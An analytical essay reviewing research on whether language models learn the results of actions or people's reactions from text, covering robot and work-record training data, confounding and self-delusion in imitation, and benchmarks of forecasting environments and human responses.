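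The reading time is plausible. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years, roughly the size of a large training corpus. The rest of the arithmetic depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

One assumption is that data collection stays at its present pace. If it doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year. Another assumption is that a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model does. Nobody knows whether this is right, and a robot whose software starts with what a model has already learned from text and pictures might need far fewer.

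The estimate also excludes data that lack precise movements. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's count, but recovering exact finger positions from flat images is extremely difficult. Simulations supply motor commands and work well for robots that fly or walk, but they are unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The comparison also leaves out Ambi's own data. Ambi's machines had recorded 22 years of sorting in four years, many times the largest remote-control dataset, but only on a narrow range of tasks.

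So the 100,000-year figure describes how lopsided the data were in mid-2025 but is a poor forecast, and Goldberg more or less used it that way. He expects general-purpose robots eventually, and wants companies to speed their arrival by deploying conventionally engineered robots and saving the data they record. He founded such a company, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the data shortage is hard to dispute.

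### What AI companies pay for

Video of people at work has since become a business. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that Memories.ai pays people around the world to wear small cameras while they cook, stock shelves or repair equipment. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a public trial of its recording platform, and that three of the five top AI labs are customers. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, describes people across India filming their household chores to train robots.

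At that monthly rate, collecting 100,000 years of footage would take about 73 years. The footage also contains no motor commands, so developers still have to translate a human hand's movements into something a robot's gripper can do. They ask for wrist cameras because a head camera may miss the moment when a hand touches an object. They also want the same task done by different people in different kitchens, variation that a single written account can't provide.

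In April 2026, Meta told its employees in the United States that it would collect data on office work by capturing their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional pictures of their screens, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). According to an internal memo, Meta's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. People use these all day and almost never write about them. By June, Meta had paused the programme after it exposed sensitive data to the whole company, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026).

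OpenAI has asked for something less detailed. Roytburg (2026) mentions in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that contractors were to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, with confidential material removed. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, they also had to supply the original request. Much like a bug report and a merged fix, a request and a finished spreadsheet show what somebody wanted and what came of it, but none of the steps in between.

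The Paris start-up OOAK tries to recover more of what public text leaves out by licensing companies' emails, chats and project files. Its chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, told Fortune that the internet gives a static account of what people wrote, whereas company records show what they were trying to do and how it turned out. He gave the example of an order for stock, which OOAK can link to the record of whether the goods reached the warehouse. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reports that OOAK pays between $50,000 and $1 million for most licences and has signed about 70 organisations. The revenue figure in the title is OOAK's own and projects two months' sales over a year.

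OOAK also gives each employee the same false name in every file, so that a reader can follow a decision from an email to a project ticket. That link is usually missing from public web text. But emails and chats are full of replies, so the AI labs that buy these records get the effects of messages along with the results of actions. The sale shows that the labs want connected records of work, but not that they already have enough conversation.

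Labs also buy practice environments, which are working copies of software where a model can attempt tasks and a grader scores the outcome. Every attempt, including the bad ones, produces a new consequence record, though the environment holds no record of past work. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one person put a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that a firm with nine staff sells environments for financial work to four leading American labs.

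Spending on this scale is decent evidence that developers think written text lacks something, but it is a poor measure of how much is missing in each field. Mercor, which sells environments among many other kinds of training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), but we can't tell from that total how much of the work concerns results of actions. Labs first bought environments for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers, even though written records in those fields were already good. Office tasks came later, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs choose whatever is valuable and easy to measure. Labs can also collect conversations from their own chatbots, so they would have little reason to buy replies even if public text contained too few.

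Paying for a simulated website doesn't guarantee that it reproduces the results of actions accurately. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that sellers often throw together a buggy copy of a website. A model that practises on such a copy learns what happens when somebody clicks "Save" there, which may differ from what happens on the real website.

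## Can a model learn to change outcomes from records of other people's actions?

An accurate record of what somebody did and what followed can still mislead a reader who wants to do the same. People usually have reasons for choosing an action, and when the text omits them, a model may predict other people's results well but misjudge what its own actions would achieve. It can partly make up for this if it knows how to try things and learn from what happens.

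### A repair record that misleads

Suppose half of a machine's faults are mild and half are severe, and technicians can tell them apart. They restart the machine for mild faults, which works 90% of the time, and replace a part for severe ones, which works 60% of the time. Their reports record the action and the result but not the type of fault.

A model trained on these reports would learn that restarts succeed 90% of the time and replacements 60%. Both figures correctly predict technicians' results. But someone who has to choose an action without seeing the fault type also needs to know how often restarting fixes severe faults and how often replacing the part fixes mild ones, and the reports don't include those rates. Suppose they are 10% and 95%.

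| | Restart | Replace the part |
|---|---|---|
| Success on mild faults | 90% | 95% (never tried) |
| Success on severe faults | 10% (never tried) | 60% |
| Success rate in the reports | 90% | 60% |
| Success rate if always done | 50% | 77.5% |

Replacing the part is the better choice for both kinds of fault. It looks worse in the reports because the technicians save it for the hard cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and call the hidden fault type a confounder. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(success | restart), the chance of success after seeing that a technician restarted the machine, is 0.9. P(success | do(restart)), the chance of success after restarting it regardless of the fault, is 0.5.

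A million more reports would only make the same misleading figures more precise. Adding the fault type to the reports would remove the false comparison, but they still wouldn't show what a restart does to a severe fault, because nobody tried it. An apprentice who sometimes chose the wrong repair and wrote down the result would supply the missing figures, but failed attempts are among the things writers most often leave out.

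### Choosing whom to argue with

The same thing happens in persuasion. A union organiser might ask colleagues to join just after they have complained about their manager, and get a lot of signatures. If her memoir quotes the requests but not the complaints, her wording will look far more persuasive than it was, and a model that uses it on a contented worker may not persuade them.

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) studied this problem at a text-based crisis counselling service in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*. They found that simple comparisons often overstated how much the counsellors' way of talking affected the outcome. For example, clients' moods might improve more when counsellors use positive language because congenial clients both invite such language and are easier to satisfy, while a client in a really difficult situation may find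 it inappropriate.

Automatic assignment removes part of the problem. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) describes a counselling platform that uses it, so counsellors cannot pick the easier clients. They can still adapt what they say to each client. Public arguments rarely have this protection. For example, *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) notes that posters on the forum ChangeMyView must be open to changing their view, so the forum should contain few attempts to persuade people who are not open to it.

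### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further mistake that a model can make when it acts by imitating such records. In the paper's simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

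A model trained on these records gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will hold the prize. If the model has to choose, it can only pick a box at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty because every opened box in the records held one. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, when only the expert's choice was. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

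In the repair example, technicians restarted only machines with mild faults, so a deluded model that restarted a machine would treat its own restart as evidence that the fault was mild. It would predict a 90% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%. If the machine stayed broken, the probability of a severe fault would be 90%, but the model would still treat the fault as certainly mild and might well restart the machine again.

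Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that didn't know which machine was best then imitated the expert. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two runs out of three, and in one of those runs it played that machine 19 times out of 20.

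The model kept choosing a machine after losing on it because each choice followed by a loss doubled the odds that the machine was the best, compared with any other machine. The expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one, so the choice multiplied the odds by six. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the loss divided them by three.

The remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, learning from their results but not from the fact that it chose them. When the simulated model did this, it chose the best machine in 14 of 15 plays, counting the last five of each of three runs.

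A developer who doesn't have the full probabilities written down has to train a model to behave this way. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model takes an action, and then an expert who can see the hidden facts reveals what he or she would have done. Training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's choice. The model learns to predict the world's responses in the ordinary way.

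This requires an expert who is available during training. If the developer has only recorded demonstrations, a recording is useless as soon as the model does something different from the expert. Another recording might begin with the action the model took, but the hidden facts behind it could be different. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and stressed that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of events.

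*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can lose the delusion without an expert if it trains on the results of its own actions. The experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and only the experts knew the correct settings of the other five. A small model trained on expert play predicted that the lock would open even when it had only guessed those five. Further training on its own games cut a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero means no delusion.

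The model's estimates of its chances of opening the padlock became more realistic, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play opened the padlock 0.05% of the time, so the first model had learned most of its ability from the expert records.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured a related weakness in real language models. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes of its own. Larger models without step-by-step reasoning had the same weakness. As in the delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, the model gives its own past output too much weight, but the two aren't quite the same because nothing is hidden in this task.

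Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training directed the models toward right answers instead of likely continuations, or that earlier turns influenced them less because their input no longer included their earlier reasoning.

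### Learning how to experiment from text

The best reply to the pessimistic view is that a model doesn't have to learn the effect of every action from text if it can learn how to discover those effects. A technician who can't see the fault type could restart the machine first and replace the part if that fails. If a failed restart doesn't affect the replacement's chances, this fixes 99.5% of mild faults and 64% of severe ones, or about 82% overall. That is better than always restarting or always replacing, and the technician doesn't need to know how often restarts work on severe faults.

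In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn to discover and use causal relationships solely by imitating an expert's recorded actions. They built small systems of five variables in which changing one variable might change others. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used what it had learned to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

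The model was trained on systems where D never affected E, even indirectly, then tested on systems where E depended most strongly on D or on a variable that acted through D. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or following correlations. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on those marked as relevant, even in combinations it had never seen.

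In one further experiment, the model could only watch a new system, not intervene in it, and did much worse. Another reduced the number of different patterns of cause and effect used in training. With 428 patterns instead of the main experiment's 1,277, the model handled new patterns less well, and with 195 it did poorly. This suggests that varied records are more useful for training than merely numerous ones.

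Lampinen and colleagues then tried a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which had learned only to predict text. In a word game, it had to work out whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It could change one feature of an object, choose an object and see whether it won. Its instructions contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could still find the answer when the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. (The researchers had chosen the best of ten sets of examples for each condition, so a typical prompt might have worked less well.)

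The model did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it found the right feature, and performance dropped most when the answer was texture. The expert tried texture last, so those examples never showed anyone testing it, and none contained more than one failed experiment. The loss of failed attempts from ordinary writing is therefore more serious, because it deprives a model of examples of how people recover from a wrong guess as well as facts about what doesn't work.

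Lampinen and colleagues rightly object to treating all text as mere observation. The data in a scientific paper come from an experiment, even if the reader did not run it. Accounts of debugging often contain interventions and results too, along with the writer's reasons. But the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues used tiny systems with a few possible actions, and they did not suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning. Their work complements that of Ortega and colleagues more than it refutes it, since the agents in their experiments learned how to investigate a new situation and then had the chance to do so.

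### Results since 2023

Later research supports the distinction but doesn't settle how much it affects large models. One reason for optimism is that text contains causal conclusions as well as raw records. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that scientific writing reflects real causes because the people who write it understand them. A repair manual can also state that restarting never fixes a cracked board, so a model doesn't have to infer this from thousands of reports.

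Reading about an experiment can still be less useful than running one. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), GPT-4o had to work out the rules of unknown systems. It did better when it chose its own tests than when it received the data from tests chosen in another run. That data came without the reasoning behind the tests, so some of the difference may come from the lack of explanations like those Lampinen and colleagues found so useful.

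Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial worlds with the same trap as the repair example, where one variable appeared to lower another but actually raised it. Small models had to predict the effect of an intervention from four or more records. With purely observational records, they got the direction right in 7 worlds out of 50 and backwards in 29. With records of interventions on the relevant variable, they got it right in 41 and backwards in 4. A mixture of both gave 18 right and 19 backwards. (In the remaining worlds they predicted almost no effect.)

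The mixed case is the most worrying, because text on any practical subject mixes the two kinds of record. Removing the observational records from the model's input restored most of its ability, so the model had learned to use interventions, but the observational records were causing errors. Since every true effect in these worlds was positive, a model could also have scored well by always predicting an increase. Xun therefore trained new models on worlds with effects in both directions. The model trained only on interventions still learned to predict the direction of an effect in worlds like those it had trained on, but the model trained on a mixture did not.

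These models had about 26 million parameters and read symbols instead of sentences. A version with 930 million parameters still got the direction backwards more often with mixed records (14 of 44 worlds) than with interventions alone (3 of 50). Much larger models that can reason about where a record came from may do better.

### Can reading about people teach social skills?

Nicholas Kees, who writes about AI safety, applied a similar argument to persuasion in 2026. Kees argued that AI systems get almost no practice dealing with people directly. They read about people or train against stand-ins for human preferences. This could teach them to predict what somebody will do, believe or want, but not to intervene in a social situation. To learn that, a model would have to practise on a substitute, such as other AI systems, or on large numbers of hired people. Kees guessed that good data would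 be very expensive and good substitutes hard to find, so even advanced systems might still have poor social skills.

Kees also said this could be wrong. General intelligence might produce good social skills without much practice, or an AI might be extremely persuasive without those skills by relying on other advantages, such as knowing more.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make it hard to argue that lack of practice keeps AI from persuading people. They fit the second alternative best, since the AI's lead over champion debaters depended on how much it could write. The AI's instructions also named a strategy that had already done well in experiments, so it didn't have to work out from its reading what changes minds.

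A system with poor social skills in every respect should have lost to the coached champions once it had to write at a human pace, but it tied with them. General intelligence or later training may explain the tie, or reading may teach more about intervening than Kees allows. Advice columns, negotiation guides and accounts of failed apologies describe what somebody tried and why it did or didn't work, which is the kind of explained intervention that helped the models of Lampinen and colleagues. The experiments can't separate these explanations. They also tested short discussions with strangers, so Kees could still be right about skills such as calming a family quarrel or winning back an angry client.

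### When the model sees what the writer saw

A large supply of records is therefore not enough to teach a model either persuasion or autonomous work. The imbalance in text can explain why persuasion is ahead of autonomous work only if hidden causes do more harm to learning autonomous work. One possible reason they would is that a model in a text conversation is in almost the same position as the people whose messages it learned from.

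Someone who answers a stranger on a forum usually knows little about that person beyond what is on the page. If the writer replies gently because the stranger sounds angry, the reason for the reply is in the text available to the model. Ortega and colleagues show that when the model has the facts behind an expert's choice, its own choice no longer distorts its predictions, and P(result | facts, action) equals P(result | facts, do(action)). They expect little trouble where the text contains most of the relevant facts. But a technician may choose a repair because of a smell or a rattle that never gets into the report.

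This advantage for conversation is plausible but far from complete. Friends rely on shared history, and a negotiator may know a price that neither side has written down. A model's own output can also mislead it in conversation. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that can't identify the author of a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats that guess as evidence and builds on it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover.

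Andreas suggests that labelling even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals, or with more information about the situations they wrote in, might improve language models. Such labels would help most for documents that contain the least evidence of what their authors knew.

Training text resembles the conditions of use in programming as well as in persuasion. A programmer at a terminal reads and types text, and an agent can see the same commands and error messages. The agent can also experiment more safely than a persuader, because it can test a change on a copy of the program and undo it, whereas a persuader can't take back a clumsy remark and try another on the same listener in the same mood. If hidden causes were the main obstacle, agents should do well at self-contained software work and worse at jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge. Measurements of autonomy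 roughly fit that prediction, but the difference they show is between situations the agent can see and those it can't, rather than between messages and actions.

Models may also do worse on long tasks for another reason, which Douglas and colleagues illustrate with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning, and anything else loses. Among people who play at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of them play a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model asked to play like a winner will usually do the same, even though it could have guaranteed a win by playing three diamonds.

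In this way, records of ordinary people could make a model too cautious about plans that need several good steps in a row. A software project needs many more such steps than a 14-minute conversation, but a persuasion campaign lasting several weeks would also need many.

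## Do models predict people's reactions better than the results of actions?

Existing tests don't show that models predict people's reactions better than the results of actions, and the tests differ too much for their scores to be compared directly. Models forecast the average result of a survey experiment well but predict individual people's responses much less reliably. Their predictions of what an action will do to a computer system range from nearly perfect to almost useless, depending on the system and on whether the models have trained on similar records.

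If ordinary text teaches models more about the effects of messages than about the results of actions, models should be better at predicting how people will react to a message than what an action will do. This should hold even when the model neither sends the message nor takes the action. Prediction is a cleaner test than a debate or a software project, where success also depends on things like how fast a model can write.

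### Choosing between two web pages

Models did badly on an early test of prediction in environments. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, recorded people carrying out 100 tasks from WebArena, the set of mock websites. They then gave each model the current page, the correct action and two candidates for the next page, and asked it to pick the real one. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.75%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did hardly better than chance. People did significantly better than all four.

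Chae and colleagues went too far in concluding that these models lacked any ability to foresee the results of their actions. The wrong answers in their test were unusually hard to reject, because each was a page from the same session, chosen for how closely its text resembled the right page's. In one example, somebody clicks "Add to Wish List", and both candidates are versions of a page called "My Wish List". Pages in this format average about 4,000 tokens, so a model could know what the button does and still miss the line that differs.

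Chae and colleagues trained their own model, whose mistakes are more informative. It had 8 billion parameters and learned to describe what an action would change on a page. In a sample of 50 wrong predictions, 42% mentioned things that weren't there, such as products the shop did not sell. Another 26% showed a poor grasp of how web pages work. For example, the model expected a search for restaurants to succeed although the agent had left the previous search terms in the box. More records of people using websites might correct errors like the one about the search box, but general knowledge of websites doesn't include which products a particular shop sells.

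### Five text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, set models the harder task of writing out the environment's whole response to an action. They used five environments that communicate in text. ALFWorld simulates a household, and SciWorld (ScienceWorld) simulates simple experiments. TextWorld generates adventure games, WebShop is a mock online shop, and StableToolBench imitates the answers that online services send to other programs. In the first four, the model predicts the response from the latest action and everything that happened before it. StableToolBench has only single exchanges.

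A prediction is an exact match only if it reproduces the response and correctly indicates whether the task is now complete. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest untrained model in most of the environments, and for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
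| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Scores without examples are a poor guide to what a model knows about consequences. On ALFWorld, GPT-5 matched only 35% of responses, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini matched 45%. But when the two models acted as agents in the same household, GPT-5 completed 91% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 8%. Three examples raised GPT-5's score from 35% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 9% to 44% on TextWorld. Three examples show a model how the simulator phrases things, but they can teach it little about how kitchens work.

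To collect data for fine-tuning, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play through each of the first three environments 40,000 times and WebShop 70,000 times, and kept both its failures and its successes. For StableToolBench they used 160,000 existing exchanges. Llama 3.1 8B learned almost exactly as well as Qwen from these records. In the household, the laboratory and the adventure games, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 records, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 7 billion.

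The trained models could simulate rooms that were not in their training data. Li and colleagues had agents attempt household tasks inside a model's simulation, with new layouts and new types of room, and the agents succeeded about as often as they did in ALFWorld.

But in ALFWorld and SciWorld, the two environments where the models scored highest, they received a full description of the starting state at the start of each task, including things hidden from the agent. If the description says that cabinet 3 contains a mug, the model can look up what the agent will see on opening that cabinet. Keeping track of everything the agent moves, heats or switches on still takes skill, but the model doesn't have to guess. Li and colleagues provided the description because even a person would find it hard to predict the next state from the task alone.

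### Why the shop is harder

In WebShop, a search returns a list of products the shop sells. The model never sees the catalogue, so it has to invent the list. Three examples didn't help Claude at all, since three searches give very little information about what a fourth will find.

These inventions matter more over a whole shopping trip. Li and colleagues had agents work inside the fine-tuned Qwen model's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment and divided the resulting success rate by the agents' usual success rate there. A ratio of 1 means plans made in the simulation worked as well as usual. The averages were 0.96 for ALFWorld, 0.91 for SciWorld and 0.92 for TextWorld, but only 0.67 for WebShop. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model could evidently predict well enough what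 happens when a shopper clicks on things, but lacked information about what the shop stocked.

Plans also failed more often when they came from weaker agents, whose odd choices were unlike anything in the training records. In one SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 records of GPT-4o with 1,000 from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The amount of data was the same, so the gain came from records that showed more ways of doing the task.

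Exact match understates how good some of these predictions were. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, and a correct prediction in different words scores zero, so Li and colleagues treat the TextWorld score as a lower limit. For StableToolBench, they also measured the word overlap between predictions and real answers. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 79 out of 100 on overlap and 49% on exact match. Claude scored only 13 on overlap even with examples, so wording alone doesn't explain its exact-match score of zero.

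Exact match would be a poor way to score predictions of human replies. People can accept an invitation in many different ways, so a model that correctly predicted a yes would nearly always get the words wrong.

### Forecasting experiments on software

The household simulator follows fixed rules, but people often take actions whose results even experts can't work out in advance. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested current models on one such case. They collected 288 proposed changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Three AI models had written the changes, half of which were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then forecast the new score from the code, its current score and the proposed change.

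Claude Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster. It got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and the squared correlation (R²) between its forecasts and the real changes was 0.49. An R² of 1 would mean that the forecasts, plotted against the real changes, lie exactly on a line. All five models underestimated the size of large changes. When a change was two standard deviations above zero, Opus 5.5 typically forecast about 1.2.

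How well models predicted the results of actions also varied widely between tasks, so no single figure summarizes it well. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments but only 0.39 for dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another.

These outcomes were hard to predict mostly because the forecasters lacked some knowledge about them, not because of chance. In a separate check, two models each wrote their own code for the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas produced nearly the same result both times.

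### Forecasting an average reaction

The best-known result about people looks much more impressive. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. In each experiment, some participants read one text, others read a different one or none, and all answered the same questions. GPT-4 answered as participants from different backgrounds, and its forecast was the difference between its average answers with and without the text. It did at least as well as human forecasters. Its forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished and so could not have been in its training data.

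Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found much the same for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was presumably also trained on an enormous number of replies, which counts against the simple claim that plentiful records of people's reactions are enough for a model to predict them.

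A correlation measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the real effects, not whether they are the right size. It would be the same if every forecast were three times too large. Bansal and colleagues note that models overestimated effects in earlier social science research but underestimated them in their own software research. The strong results also come mainly from surveys. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlations that Hewitt and colleagues found were low for field experiments, where researchers observe people in ordinary life, and for differences in how groups such as men and women respond. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with weaker results on complex social issues.

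The most careful recent work also checks whether models forecast the size of effects accurately. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and compared the forecasts with results that became public only after the models' training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. They gave wider ranges for the effects they forecast less accurately, and about 80% of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%.

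This is strong evidence that models can forecast how groups of people respond. It is weaker evidence about messages, since many economic studies test programmes and rules. Two of the studies in Vivalt's collection were about school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. A phone ban is an action, even though its effects are on people.

### Predicting one person

A model can forecast the average effect of a message without being able to predict how any particular person will react. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a new tram line from 40% to 45% of residents. A forecast of a five-point rise would be exactly right, but it would not show which residents changed their minds, or whether 5% switched in favour or 15% did while 10% switched against.

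In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for each person's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, after every message. They sorted 84 of the conversations by how opinions moved and found two groups. The 44 people in one group moved by about 4 points on average, and the 40 in the other moved by about 44, mostly early on, before drifting partway back. The overall average was about 23 points, which describes neither group.

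Language models imitated these people rather badly when simply told to play the part. Moore and colleagues had another model rate, out of 100, how human each conversation and its changes of opinion looked. Conversations with real people scored 80, while those with a model playing the part scored about 65. A naive persuader also swayed this model too easily. A simulator that kept an explicit set of linked beliefs and adjusted them after each argument scored 81. These simulations ran without step-by-step reasoning, and a model judged them, so the best current systems may do better than the score of 65 suggests.

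Models may be better at following a theory of belief than at identifying which theory fits a given person. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed that large models can update beliefs according to an equation when instructed to, including equations for biased reasoning, but somebody still has to choose the equation.

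Information about the individual helps models a lot. The introduction to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to language models. The models reproduced each person's answers to a long social survey 85% as accurately as the people did themselves two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, the model would match about 68% of them. But the survey mostly covers what people already think, and a stable opinion about taxes is easier to predict than a reaction to a new argument about taxes.

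Other results are less encouraging. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins" of real people failed to replicate those people's views. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and that nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions. We would expect these mistakes from a model that has learned each group's typical answer and gives it too often.

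Ordinary pretraining leaves room for improvement in predicting people, as it did for environments, and training on individual responses helps as training on action traces did. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies excluded from training, their 14-billion-parameter model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than it had before fine-tuning, and 13% better than GPT-4o.

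A persuader might not need to predict individuals. The AI systems that beat champion debaters had the same general instructions whoever they were talking to. If models persuade without predicting individuals, they need to know how audiences react in general, which is what they predict best.

### Why the scores do not compare

Claude Opus 5.5 has taken two tests in which each question had two possible answers. In Jung and An's test, it picked the headline that drew more clicks 72% of the time. In the test by Bansal and colleagues, it correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm a program 82% of the time. Because the tests share a format, the higher score on the second could be mistaken for evidence that the model predicts the results of actions better than people's reactions.

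This comparison is weak evidence, because the questions were not equally hard. Journalists at one website wrote the competing headlines for each article, and presumably thought any of them might do well. Some of the program changes were meant to help and others to harm, and the model could read the exact code. If the journalists had written half of their headlines to repel readers, picking the winner would have been easier.

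Base rates can distort a comparison just as badly, because a forecaster that always predicts success will look accurate wherever most actions succeed. Correlations have a similar weakness, because they depend on how much the cases differ. It is easier to forecast which of a hundred messages will have large effects when some are shocking and others trivial than when they are all similar. The same limitation applies to the R² of 0.87 that Khandelwal and colleagues reported for likes per view.

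The targets can also differ in how definite they are. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a post about simulated survey respondents, Recht (2026) distinguishes predicting a definite quantity, such as a count of ballots, from estimating a vague one, such as how many people would vote for a candidate today. A website's next page is definite, whereas an average shift in agreement depends partly on the question's wording. Even data that look convincingly human may not help forecast effects, which is the point made in the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026).

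The studies by Vivalt and by Bansal and colleagues are more comparable, since in both, GPT-6 Astra forecast the numerical effect of a planned change from a written description. In economics, Astra's average squared error was 39% lower than it would have been from guessing the other papers' average effect. For the software experiments, the slope and R² that Bansal and colleagues report imply that its squared error was about 30% lower than from guessing the average change. Sampling noise makes economic results harder to forecast, and where Vivalt could correct for it, Astra's error was 55% lower than the baseline's.

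On these figures, the same model is somewhat better at forecasting what happens to people than what happens to software, but the difference could easily come from how the researchers chose the papers and the programs. The comparison is also between actions that affect people and actions that affect software, so it provides little evidence about messages.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use messages and actions from the same place, such as an online shop, where randomised trials run constantly. Some trials change the wording of an email, and others change the website's code or the way the warehouse packs boxes. For each trial, the model would read a description of the situation and what the shop did, with all descriptions the same length. It would then give probabilities for four possible results. For an email trial, these could be the four quarters of all email trials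 ranked by their effect on orders, while packing trials could be ranked by their effect on breakages. All the trials would have to be more recent than the model's training data.

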